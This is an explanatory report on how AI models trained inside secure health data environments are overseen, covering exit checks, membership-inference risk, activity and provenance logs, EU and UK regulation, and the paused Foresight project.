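# Real-time oversight and explainability of AI models built inside health data environments

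## Health data environments and the models built in them

A health data environment is a secure computing system in which approved people analyse patient records without removing them. An analyst signs in from an ordinary laptop, works on a remote desktop with no open internet connection, and can take out only results that staff have checked. The English policy paper *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) lists four things that an organisation controls through such a system: who becomes a user, which data each user can access, what users do there, and what they take out.

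Health bodies traditionally sent approved teams a copy of the data to analyse on their own machines. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* that whoever released the copy risked losing control of it. The UK's Office for National Statistics has run a secure alternative since 2003, and many later environments followed its design. Cancer Research UK (2024) described a planned network for England of one national and 11 regional environments, which should cut about 7,000 points of data access to 12.

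Health data environments have several names, but they differ less than the names suggest. British researchers mostly use "trusted research environment" (TRE), and the English health service uses "secure data environment" (SDE). "Safe haven" and "databank" are also in use, and the term in EU law is "secure processing environment". The EU definition requires that the provider be able to "determine and supervise all data processing actions", and it expressly includes calculations by algorithms, so it covers training an AI model. *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026), which is expert guidance, not law, reduces the definition to two conditions, isolation and monitoring. These environments will soon matter more in Europe, because the European Health Data Space Regulation (available on EUR-Lex) makes them the only route to patient-level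 data under its permits.

### The Five Safes

Most British environments organise their rules around the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics introduced in 2003. "Safe people" means that users must be trained and authorised, and must promise not to re-identify anyone. "Safe projects" means that the data owners must approve each project's purpose as serving the public good. "Safe data" means that staff remove names and unneeded detail from the records before users see them. "Safe setting" refers to the locked environment, and "safe outputs" refers to the check on whatever leaves it.

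The framework divides a decision into parts but sets no threshold for approval, and strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. For example, Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, argue that analysing very sensitive records is acceptable only because of controls on people, projects, settings and outputs. They also warn that AI models cast doubt on the output control, because it depends on a human checker being able to read what is leaving the environment.

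### One model, from proposal to patient

In a hypothetical example, a university team wants to build a hospital deterioration predictor and train it on 200,000 past admissions. The model would use an inpatient's age, vital signs and recent blood results to estimate the chance that the patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It would alert the ward when that chance exceeds a set threshold.

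The team first submits a proposal. A data access committee, acting for the organisation responsible for the records, judges the purpose and the risks, and an ethics committee reviews the research. Both are oversight bodies, meaning bodies that can approve, question, restrict or stop a model. The term also covers the environment's operator, Europe's health data access bodies, data protection authorities, medical device regulators and public panels. The committees can review only a plan at this stage, because no model exists. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), a green paper from a publicly funded British project, advises the team and the operator to agree at this stage on how the model will leave the environment. It also advises the operator to set aside some records for later tests and never give them to the team.

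Once the committees approve, the operator's staff pick out the relevant admissions and pseudonymise them, replacing names and hospital numbers with codes. The named team members then see the records row by row, in full clinical detail. The operator sees who signs in and which files move. The committees see neither the records nor this activity. Lehväslaiho and colleagues recommend that the operator's administrators not look at the records, but they don't make this a strict rule because users may need an administrator's help in exceptional situations.

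Training comes next. A model is a program with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the program makes fewer mistakes on past cases with known outcomes. In the simplest version of the predictor, a logistic regression, the estimated risk p is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is one input, such as heart rate, each w is the weight assigned to that input in training, and b is a constant. The team also chooses hyper-parameters, which are settings that stay fixed during training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Only the team monitors the model during training. Unless the operator has installed tools to inspect the model, it has only its ordinary logs, which record that a program ran but not what information the parameters contain.

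The team evaluates the predictor on admissions held out of training. If the model does much better on the training admissions than on the held-out ones, it has overfitted, meaning that it reproduces the cases it was trained on instead of capturing patterns that hold for other patients. The team sees every score, but the committees will usually see only a selection later, in a report or a published paper.

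When the team asks to take the model out, the file moves to a separate export zone for the exit check, which every file must pass before it leaves. Operators often call this step an airlock, but it is unrelated to the AI Airlock, the UK medicines regulator's test programme for AI medical devices. Output-checking staff then examine the model, often for the first time. Following DARE UK's recommendations, they read the training code, check the file type, and compare the file's size with that of the training data, since a file of similar size could contain the data itself. They also run simulated attacks using the records that the operator set aside. If the model passes, the operator records the release in a public register, where a patient might first learn that the model exists.

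Once a hospital installs the predictor, ward staff see the score beside a named patient, and the hospital can see the inputs, the alerts and what happened afterwards. The operator, who until then could see more than anyone else outside the team, sees nothing unless a contract requires the hospital to report back. The English environment policy does not extend to direct patient care, and DARE UK left medical device regulation out of its scope. Kerasidou and colleagues found the chain of responsibility unclear once a model has left the environment.

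### Why a trained model is not a table

A checker who reviews a table of results can apply a simple rule, such as that no cell may describe fewer than ten people. A model file has no comparable counts to check. Jefferson and colleagues describe the file as holding the architecture (how the parts of the model connect), the parameters, and often some configuration details such as variable names. With 20 inputs, the logistic regression above has 21 parameters, few enough for a checker to read them all. A small neural network with the same inputs and two layers of 100 units has 12,301 parameters, and no single parameter represents a symptom or a person.

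Some types of model contain patient records by design. A k-nearest-neighbours model makes a prediction by looking up the most similar past patients, so its file has to include their records. Support vector machines also keep some of their training rows. Other types contain indirect traces of patients. For example, a decision tree may have a branch that only one patient reached. A checker could find that branch by hand in a single tree, but could hardly do so in a forest of several hundred trees whose branches overlap. A dishonest researcher could also deliberately hide records among a model's parameters.

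Disclosure risk is the chance that a released table, explanation or model reveals something about an identifiable person. Much of the testing of models concerns one form of this risk, membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in the training data. How much this matters depends on who was in the data. Membership in the deterioration predictor's training set shows that someone was once an inpatient. DARE UK give a more serious example, a model that predicts the outcome of cancer treatment. Every training record belongs to a cancer patient, so membership reveals the diagnosis.

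Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly calls members. Suppose two attackers each test 1,000 training records and 1,000 others:

| | Training records called members | Other records called members | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct verdicts overall |
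|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious attacker | 60 | 10 | 6% | 1% | 52.5% |
| Indiscriminate attacker | 550 | 500 | 55% | 50% | 52.5% |

Both attackers have the same overall accuracy, which is barely better than chance. However, the cautious attacker is right about 60 of the 70 people it identifies as members, while the indiscriminate attacker is right little more than half the time. The cautious attack is a serious breach for those 60 patients, but this is not visible in the average, so DARE UK tells operators not to rely on average measures alone.

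DARE UK's 2022 literature search found no actual data breach from a trained model. DARE UK attributed this to how new the practice was, particularly with health data, so the lack of known breaches is weak evidence of safety. Jefferson and colleagues report interviews with 14 British and 6 international environments, none of which had mature processes for checking models at the time. Common practice is still being developed, and the 2026–27 strategy of HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, includes plans to develop shared guidelines for AI work in these environments.

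### Models that leave and models that stay

An operator can respond to this risk in two ways. One is to test the model and release it only if it appears to retain no personal data. After release, anyone who has the file can inspect the parameters and query the model as often as they like, so the tests have to assume an attacker with unlimited queries.

The alternative is to keep the model file behind a controlled service, which accepts inputs from permitted users, returns predictions and limits the number of queries. The model can then stay inside the environment, where the operator can monitor it or switch it off. Foresight, which researchers applied to 57 million de-identified records within NHS England's environment, is the best-known British case of work on this scale inside such an environment. DARE UK also allows a trusted third party or the research team to host the service. The model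 then leaves the environment, but its users never hold the file. DARE UK considers limits built into software on a hospital's own machines much easier to break than those of a secure web service.

Keeping the deterioration predictor inside the environment would be awkward, because each ward would have to send live patient data into a system designed to have no open connections and then wait for a score. Staying inside suits a model that serves a few approved researchers far better than one that has to score every inpatient around the clock.

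### What monitoring can mean

People in this field use the word "monitoring" for three activities that have little in common.

Operators monitor the people and programs in the environment, logging who signs in, which files move and, more contentiously, what else each user does there. Lehväslaiho and colleagues expect this continuous monitoring to catch the most obvious breaches, many of them unintentional. They think it is nearly impossible to define in advance what would make a novel research result sensitive.

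Researchers and output checkers can also monitor what the model retains about patients, both during training and at the exit check. A team can limit retention beforehand with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a computation's output. The parameters epsilon and delta define this limit. DARE UK notes that the protection tends to reduce accuracy.

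Hospitals and regulators mostly care how well the model works. Its performance can decay through drift, a change over time in the model's inputs, in the outcomes, or in the relation between them. New blood pressure monitors that read slightly high would change the predictor's inputs. A bad influenza season would cause more patients to deteriorate, and a better treatment for sepsis would lower the risk associated with the same blood results.

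A good result in one of these activities is not evidence about the other two. The team could obey every rule of the environment and still produce a model from which its training patients can be identified, and a model that retains nothing about any individual could still miss half the deteriorating patients on a ward.

Oversight bodies also want explanations. An explanation describes why a model gave a particular output, or what the model relies on in general, and is made to answer a stated question for a stated reader. For example, a doctor may ask why one patient scored 0.8, while a committee may ask whether the scores depend on ethnicity. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful.

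Monitoring is real-time if its result arrives in time to stop or change the action being checked, and periodic otherwise. Even an exit check that takes two weeks is real-time with respect to the release, because the file can't leave until the check is finished. A nightly log review is periodic with respect to a forbidden file transfer at noon, because the transfer happens hours before staff read the log. On the ward, software can reject an impossible heart rate before the predictor produces a score, but nobody can check the score against the true outcome that quickly. The time between a prediction and knowing the true outcome is called the label delay. For this predictor it can last 24 hours, and ward staff have to decide whether to act on an alert long before then.

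## What oversight bodies are entitled to know

A data access committee approves, from a written plan, a model that predicts patient deterioration, and ward staff later see only the model's scores. An oversight body's legal powers determine what it can find out about the model between approval and use, and these powers vary considerably from one body to another.

| Body | Question it must answer | Evidence it can ask for | When it can step in |
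|---|---|---|---|
| Data access committee | Does this use fit the purpose for which the data are available? | The proposal, the datasets and the reason for needing each | Before access, and when the team changes or renews its agreement |
| Ethics committee | Is the research acceptable? | The protocol and plans for informing and involving patients | Before the research starts, and at major amendments |
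| Environment operator | Are users keeping to the rules, and is this file safe to release? | Logs, code, the model file and test results | At any time inside the environment, and at the exit check |
| Health data access body (EU) | Does the work match the permit? | The application, logs, audits and download requests | Before the permit, during the work and at download |
| Data protection authority | Is the use of personal data lawful? | Any information it needs for an investigation | At any time, before or after release |
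| Medical device regulator | Is the product safe, and does it perform as claimed? | Technical documents, clinical evidence and incident reports | From clinical testing or marketing onwards |
| Public panel | Would patients find this use reasonable? | Whatever the organisers provide | Usually at the design and approval stages |

Some of these bodies, such as NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, can only advise. *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data*, by the group's chair, Fistein, describes its work as expert advice and assurance. A senior NHS England official makes the decision. An ethics committee may have no role if the work doesn't count as research. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics review in the NHS, has asked for clearer rules on when AI work counts as research (HRA, 2026).

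Oversight bodies also learn little about what happens after approval unless someone goes back to check. In June 2026 NHS England spent four days remotely auditing GRAIL, a cancer-testing company, against its contract, its data sharing agreement and its own policies. Such an audit can uncover a breach only after it has happened.

### What EU law requires inside the environment

The European Health Data Space Regulation builds oversight around the data permit. Under Article 68, the permit must describe the purpose in detail, name the people who will have access, and list the datasets, available tools and duration. A health data access body can add "specific conditions", which seems to let it require privacy tests during training, although the article doesn't mention models. A team that needs to change the permit must apply for an amendment, so a change of purpose should produce a decision that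 an auditor can find.

Article 73 covers the environment itself. Each user needs an individual identity, and the operator must log who did what. It must keep these logs for as long as auditors need them to verify all the processing, and access logs for at least a year. Access bodies must arrange regular audits, including by third parties, and correct any faults found. They must also review every download request, so that users take out only non-personal data.

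Article 74 divides legal responsibility between the research team and the access body. The team is the controller for its work under the permit, so it is legally responsible for how and why it uses the data. The access body is a processor acting on the team's behalf when it provides the environment, but a controller in its own right when it carries out its regulatory tasks, including supervising the team.

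Patients have weaker means of intervening. They can complain to the access body, which must tell them what it decides. They can also opt out of research use at any time, but opting out does not affect permits the body has already issued. If a patient opts out the day after the body grants the predictor's permit, their data can stay in the predictor's training data.

A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, and the operator must delete the data within six months of the permit expiring. The access body may keep the formula for recreating the dataset if the user asks. A model can easily still be in use after its training data has been deleted. If a hospital discovered a serious fault in the predictor a year after deletion, investigators would have to rebuild the dataset to repeat any test that needs the original records.

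### When a model is itself personal data

Because only non-personal data may leave the environment, an EU access body has to decide whether a trained model contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, rejected the assumption that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of anyone in the training data must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident.

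Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. The Board names membership inference among the attacks that developers should test against. Its standard applies to each person, so a low average risk is not enough. In the earlier example, the developer would have to account for the 60 patients the cautious attacker identified. The Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", which leaves access bodies and authorities to argue over one.

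The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a similar approach in an October 2026 report on ten large developers of foundation models, which are general models that others adapt to many tasks. According to the law firm Hunton, the ICO considers that a model may fall under data protection law if it contains training data in a way that permits singling out, linkability or extraction. Singling out means distinguishing one person or isolating that person's records, and linkability means identifying a person or group by combining several records. The ICO wants a case-by-case assessment that includes the safeguards around the model. The same parameters could therefore count as personal data if anyone can download them, but fall outside data protection law if they can be used only through a well-controlled service.

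The ICO's report was not about hospital models, so it applies here by analogy. A k-nearest-neighbours model contains patient records, and removing the names doesn't make them anonymous. The simplest form of the deterioration predictor, with 21 parameters fitted to 200,000 admissions, would be much easier to defend as anonymous. Large neural networks fall between these two, and whether they count as anonymous depends on test results.

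If a model is personal data, whoever holds it needs a lawful basis and, for health data, a further legal condition. Patients may also have rights to access their data, object to its use or have it erased. Hunton report that the ICO will not accept technical complexity as an excuse for ignoring these rights. If the model is anonymous, data protection law no longer covers the model file, but it still covers the training that produced the file and every live patient record that a hospital feeds into it.

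In the European Board's view, unlawful training should not make later use of a model unlawful if the model is truly anonymous. If the model still contains personal data, a hospital adopting it should check how the developer obtained that data. Authorities can order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model, so a hospital that skips this check could lose a tool it relies on.

### What EU law adds after release

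The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly applies later in a model's life. Article 2 exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A team training the predictor inside a health data environment therefore has few duties under the Act, but the data protection and health data rules apply in full.

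Once someone markets the predictor for use on wards, it would probably count as high-risk, because medical software of this kind normally needs approval from an outside assessor. Several duties then apply:

- **Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26):** the system must record events automatically, and the provider and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Transparency (Article 13):** the provider must give the hospital enough information to interpret the scores and know the system's limits.
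- **Human oversight (Article 14):** staff must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Post-market monitoring (Article 72):** the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

None of this gives patients a general right to an explanation of a score. Article 86 creates a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for uses on the Act's own high-risk list, such as emergency triage. Article 86 does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only because of product law.

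Despite the exemption for development, a provider must later produce technical documentation on how it trained the model and on which data. Article 74 of the Act also entitles market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, to full access to the training and test datasets where necessary. A company that trained its model in a locked environment has no copy to give them, so the authority would have to inspect the data inside the environment before the operator deletes them. The team should therefore record the dataset's composition and its own training choices while it has access, and take that record out through the exit check.

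These duties do not yet apply to the predictor. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The health data rules start in stages (Chambers, *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*). The European Commission plans to adopt rules for HealthData@EU, the network for cross-border access, in the last quarter of 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Virtual And Digital Health Digest*, 2026).

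| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The European Health Data Space Regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's detailed rules on secure processing environments |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for uses on its own high-risk list |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 26 March 2029 | Research access under the health data rules for most data, and the planned HealthData@EU rules |
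| March 2031 | Research access for remaining categories, such as genomic data |

Arnold & Porter report that MedTech Europe, an industry association, has asked the Commission to clarify whether a device that combines fixed rules with AI counts wholly or only partly as an AI system. The answer would affect how much of the device the logging and monitoring duties cover.

### The National Commission and planned changes to models

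British policy is also moving towards more checking after release. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission to advise on a new framework, and its remit included accountability and clinical practice as well as device safety (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation was sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion across the health service.

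The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to Mondaq, recommendations 1 to 23 concern regulation over a product's whole life, 24 to 34 the division of responsibility, and 35 to 44 trust and transparency. Two recommendations bear directly on what happens when a model leaves its environment. In Recommendation 18, the Commission asks for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information on performance and safety. In Recommendation 28, it asks manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out their responsibilities in contracts, including who delivers the risk controls. Such a contract could still leave out the environment operator, because it is between the manufacturer and the healthcare provider.

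Under Recommendation 37, the MHRA would communicate safety concerns clearly to the public. Under Recommendation 42, developers would receive early written advice on matters such as device classification and monitoring after launch. Arnold & Porter also list staged authorisations for new models, continuous monitoring after launch and stronger enforcement powers.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations in September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter. Acceptance commits it to reform but does not by itself create any new duty. A health bill before Parliament would allow ministers to create a licensing regime for devices, but it leaves the details to later regulations. In the meantime, the third phase of the AI Airlock will test ways to monitor devices after launch.

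Recommendation 6 would introduce predetermined change control plans, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses. Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

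For example, a plan for the predictor might allow yearly retraining on recent admissions, provided the new version catches at least as many deteriorating patients in a fixed test set. Adding doctors' notes as an input would fall outside such a plan. The plan lets the regulator judge the method of change in advance, but separate monitoring is needed to detect whether an unchanged model is getting worse on the wards. If the retraining data sit in a health data environment, the team also needs continuing permission to use them, and each new version must pass the exit check before it leaves.

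### Foresight: a secure model with disputed authority

The best-documented British dispute over authority concerned Foresight, a generative model that never left its data environment. Foresight predicts a patient's next medical event from the sequence of earlier ones, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the records covered more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023.

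In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the researchers hoped to find groups of patients at high risk early enough to help them. Lead researcher Chris Tomlinson argues that a model can serve all patients only if it is trained on data from all kinds of patients. National data include minority groups and rare diseases that smaller studies often miss. The announcement also says members of the public helped to approve and shape the research.

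The technical controls were substantial. Only approved researchers could use the data, and both the data and the trained model stayed inside NHS England's environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing infrastructure but could not see the data, the model or its outputs. NHS England told Digital Health News that staff checked results before releasing them from the environment, to make sure nobody could use them to identify a patient (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

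The argument was about permission. General practitioners (GPs) had supplied some of the records for COVID-19 purposes. The joint GP IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it these data were training an AI model. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, points out that GPs are data controllers and wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond their agreed scope. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, the committee questioned the project's lawfulness in a letter to NHS England. It also asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner.

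NHS England replied that the project ran under a data sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed. *Medical Records*, a written parliamentary answer by health minister Merron (2025), gives the details. The GP group had advised on the wider research programme in June 2020 and July 2021. NHS data advisers had also reviewed the agreement several times, but not individual projects. Under the agreement, that was the job of the programme's oversight committee, which included an NHS representative and reported to NHS England every quarter.

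It can therefore be true both that a GP body had reviewed the agreement and that GP leaders had not heard of Foresight. The campaign group medConfidential says the project started in 2023, about two years after the GP advisers last considered the programme. The programme's committee had the power to approve Foresight under the agreement, but that did not settle whether a generative model fell within the COVID-19 purpose.

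Minutes from NHS England (2025) show that on 15 May officials told the Advisory Group for Data that this use of data was "novel" and that internal work on its governance was under way. NHS England paused the project on 29 May. According to the 5 June minutes from NHS England (2025), its data protection office was reviewing the data sharing, and the research team had already been told not to start new projects under the agreement.

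A week later the advisory group examined eight other projects waiting under the same agreement. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records that the group supported four. Most members did not support the other four, chiefly because COVID-19 was not central enough or the purpose was too broad. The group also asked whether any of the eight would use AI, and advised the data controllers to find out how people would use the resulting models after the projects ended. It gave no verdict on Foresight, which would have faced the same question about scope because its title referred to patients' trajectories across the pandemic, but its publicity promised predictions of heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses in general.

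In a complaint to the ICO dated 6 July 2025, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the campaign group medConfidential argues that the records were still personal data. It says the dates on which a woman gave birth to three or more children, for instance, are almost certainly unique and can be used to find the rest of her history. It also alleges that the team never assessed how to prove that the model contained no personal data. The group is a committed opponent, and it wrongly states that the advisers rejected a majority of the pending projects, when they supported half.

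Even medConfidential accepted that the model remained in a locked folder under NHS England's control, and said the matter was important but not urgent. The pause was effective because the model had been contained, so there were no outside copies to recall. But containment did not resolve whether the COVID-19 purpose covered the training, or whether GP representatives should have had a say.

NHS England's project page, last edited on 14 July 2025, describes Foresight as paused and gives no outcome for the data protection review. In September 2025 the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) recorded a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model. The ICO withheld part of that correspondence.

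## Recording what people and programs do inside the environment

Oversight bodies are rarely present when a team builds a model, so they depend on records of what happened inside the environment. The basic record is the activity log, a list of events that the environment's software writes automatically as people and programs work. The law requires EU operators to keep one. British operators can follow the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE), a voluntary specification developed by operators, researchers and members of the public. Version 2.0 appeared in June 2026, and each of its requirements is mandatory, recommended or optional.

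### From log-in to file request

Suppose a researcher on the deterioration predictor team signs in, queries the admissions data, trains a model and asks to take it out. A log detailed enough for an audit would contain entries like these:

| Event | What the entry should contain | What software can stop immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Log-in | Account, time, network address, result of the second identity check | A log-in that fails the second check |
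| Database query | Account, text of the query, dataset version, number of rows returned | A query to another project's data |
| Change to the data | Old and new versions, and the code that made the change | A change from outside the approved process |
| Code run | Account, program and its version, start and end times | Installation of a blocked software package |
| Training job | Code version, settings, data read, files written, computing time | A job that would exceed the project's budget |
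| File request | Account, file name, size and fingerprint, reviewers' decision | Any transfer before approval |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, so two people can confirm they have the same file by comparing fingerprints instead of reading it line by line.

SATRE requires operators to give every user a separate account and to record usage data, such as the number of users and projects. It recommends, but does not require, recording who accessed which dataset and when, and logging changes to the input data. An operator could therefore meet the mandatory requirements and still be unable to tell an auditor who opened a particular dataset.

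The times in a log are useful only if they come from a clock that users can't change. A central server should stamp each entry in universal time, which avoids confusion when the clocks go back and lets an auditor put events from different machines in order.

The log also needs protection from the people it describes, including administrators. The usual approach is to copy each entry immediately to a separate store, where software can add entries but nobody can edit them. An operator can also chain the entries together:

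hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the function that calculates a fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so if someone deletes entry 40, the fingerprint stored with entry 41 no longer matches. The chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. An administrator with full control of the store could also recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as an auditor. SATRE does not require tamper-evident logs, so a committee that wants them has to ask for them.

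Software scans logs for unusual patterns, security staff look at the resulting alerts, and auditors take samples or search the logs after a complaint, so nobody reads most of the entries. An alert does not stop anything by itself, so it counts as real-time monitoring only if someone reads it and acts in time.

### What one English environment does

The Eastern England SDE (2026), an NHS environment, published a self-assessment on 10 July 2026. It used the earlier version 1.1 of SATRE and scored itself from 0 to 2 on each requirement.

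Several of its controls act immediately. Data providers must send a list of files with each file's digital fingerprint, and a file that isn't on the list never gets past the arrival area. Researchers can't copy anything out of the remote desktop, and can paste in at most 512 characters. They can start computers as needed, but only within the project's budget.

The service desk also receives alerts when security software detects a possible fault, or when network traffic or storage costs rise suddenly. Some engineers could reach every area of the system, but they would have to raise their own privileges to decrypt the data, which also triggers an alert. The environment offers support on a best-efforts basis during business hours, so an alert on a Saturday night could wait until Monday unless security staff have separate arrangements.

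The operator gave the environment full marks for recording who accesses which datasets and when. However, its answer refers to a database of project settings and a public register of data uses, which show the data each project was entitled to use but not each time someone opened them. The operator also reported that the environment's managers do not yet receive regular reports on information governance, and that it had planned a simulated security incident but not carried one out. There is therefore better evidence that the environment collects logs than that staff could use them well in an emergency. All of this is self-reported, though the operator also says the environment is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard that involves outside audits.

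### Rebuilding a model from its provenance record

A log lists events across all users in the order they happened, but an auditor tracing where one model came from needs to see how those events are connected. The University of Aberdeen's *DARE UK SARA project final reports now available online* describes data provenance as information about the origins of data, the actions performed on them and the agents involved. A model's provenance record contains the same kind of information about a model file. DARE UK recommends storing a snapshot of the software that produced any model approved for release, so that an auditor can reproduce the model.

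For the deterioration predictor, the record might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data extract | Admissions extract, version 3, 250,000 rows, fingerprint 9f2c… |
| Extraction code | Version a41e…, which selected and pseudonymised the rows |
| Training code | Version 7d3b… |
| Software | Stored image of the operating system and packages, fingerprint 58b0… |
| Settings | Logistic regression, 20 inputs, 200,000 training rows, random seed 42 |
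| Training run | Job 5127, account u-0382, 4 March 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:09:47 |
| Final file | predictor_v1, 21 parameters, fingerprint c07a…, exit request 219 |

The random seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as which admissions it uses for training. Without it, a second run could pick different patients and produce different weights.

To rebuild the predictor, the auditor retrieves version 3 of the extract and checks its fingerprint. A mismatch means someone has changed the data since the training run. The auditor then loads the stored software, runs the recorded version of the training code with the same settings, and compares the result with the released file. For a logistic regression, the 21 parameters should agree almost exactly. A neural network's parameters may differ slightly even when the record is correct, because graphics processors can add numbers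 in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. The auditor can compare predictions instead, for example by requiring that no patient's estimated risk differ by more than 0.001. A larger difference suggests the record is missing a step.

The log of other training jobs is also useful because it shows how many versions of the model the team tried, which the final model's provenance record would not. If the team trained 60 versions and released the one that scored best on the held-out admissions, the reported score probably overstates that model's performance, because some of its advantage over the other versions was luck.

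These links are easier to enforce for the data than for the model. In Eastern England, prepared data can reach researchers only through an automated process tied to a specific version of the preparation code, and changing a finished dataset requires a new project identifier. But researchers get version-control tools for their own analysis and decide how to use them. They can also work in notebooks, which let them run pieces of code in any order. A researcher might correct some blood results in memory, train the predictor, and then save code that does not include the correction. The saved code would look complete, but an auditor who ran it would get a different model.

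Keeping a model reproducible also costs money. DARE UK advises operators to consider the cost of maintaining the data and software when a model becomes a certified medical device.

### Interactive workspaces and OpenSAFELY

Eastern England gives researchers an interactive workspace, a remote desktop where they can open the records, try an analysis and see the result straight away. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed OpenSAFELY for analysing English GP records. According to the institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025), researchers write code using dummy data and submit it, and the system runs it on the real records, which the researchers never handle. SATRE lists this kind of design as optional.

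OpenSAFELY publishes a log of all the requests it runs. Each entry in the *Event log* gives the project, the researcher's name, the start time, the number of jobs and whether they succeeded. For example, a University of Bristol team studying events after COVID-19 submitted a request for 904 jobs on 9 September 2025, and it failed with one job complete. Three days later, a new request from the same workspace had finished 836 of its 896 jobs. OpenSAFELY also requires researchers to publish all their analysis code.

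An outsider can therefore check who ran an analysis and when, and whether the code fits the approved purpose. In the Foresight dispute, a public job log would have let GP leaders find the first training job on the day it ran.

Outsiders still can't rerun the code on the real records, and they have to trust the operator not to leave anything out of the log, though they have some ways to check. The Bennett Institute (2021) publishes the platform's source code, so a specialist can inspect how it works. Requests are also numbered, and the numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* had passed 26,300 by June 2026. If the numbers run consecutively across the service, a deleted request would leave a gap.

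For an interactive workspace, outsiders can usually see only a register of approved projects. The operator may have far more detailed logs, but publishing them would be risky because a researcher looking at real patient records might type a patient's exact admission date into a query that is then logged. The Bennett Institute says it can share its logs safely because its tools prevent researchers from viewing the raw data.

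Even so, OpenSAFELY has had to restrict another kind of log, the messages a program prints as it runs to help its author find errors, because careless code can print patient rows among them. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* forbids commands that would print such rows when run on real data, and staff can audit the code that users submit. Since December 2025, users have seen only the last 10 kilobytes of these messages, typically a few hundred lines, though the operator keeps the full version (OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025)).

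All this makes research slower and more limited. A researcher can't look at a strange value to see what went wrong, and an error may appear only when the code runs on real records. Failed attempts are also public, under the researcher's name.

The restriction on methods matters more for AI. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, allows logistic regression and survival models but does not support neural networks, random forests, gradient boosting or large language models. Researchers need exceptional permission to use these methods, even for work they don't plan to release. The stated reasons are computing costs, the difficulty of checking outputs, privacy risks, and the views of patients and GPs. The 21-parameter predictor would be an acceptable type of model, but the 12,301-parameter version would not. OpenSAFELY is good evidence that a public job log can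 work for conventional statistics at large scale, but it has not tested such a log on the models that are hardest to oversee.

### Assistants and agents

A program may now do part of a user's work in an environment. A language-model assistant suggests code or text, which a researcher can accept or reject. An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database connection or a program that runs code. Each use of a tool is known as a tool call.

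Operators' policies on AI differ widely, and some were written with trained models in mind more than assistants:

| Operator | Current rule |
|---|---|
| UK LLC, which links British long-term population studies | Nobody may bring in a pre-trained model or take any model out |
| Genomics England | Researchers may bring in trained models after review, but not take them out |
| Health Informatics Centre (HIC), Dundee | No sensitive data in AI tools without specific approval, and a person must review outputs |
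| National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), United States | No AI tools in its restricted "Aging" environment |
| UK Biobank | No participant-level data in publicly available generative AI models |

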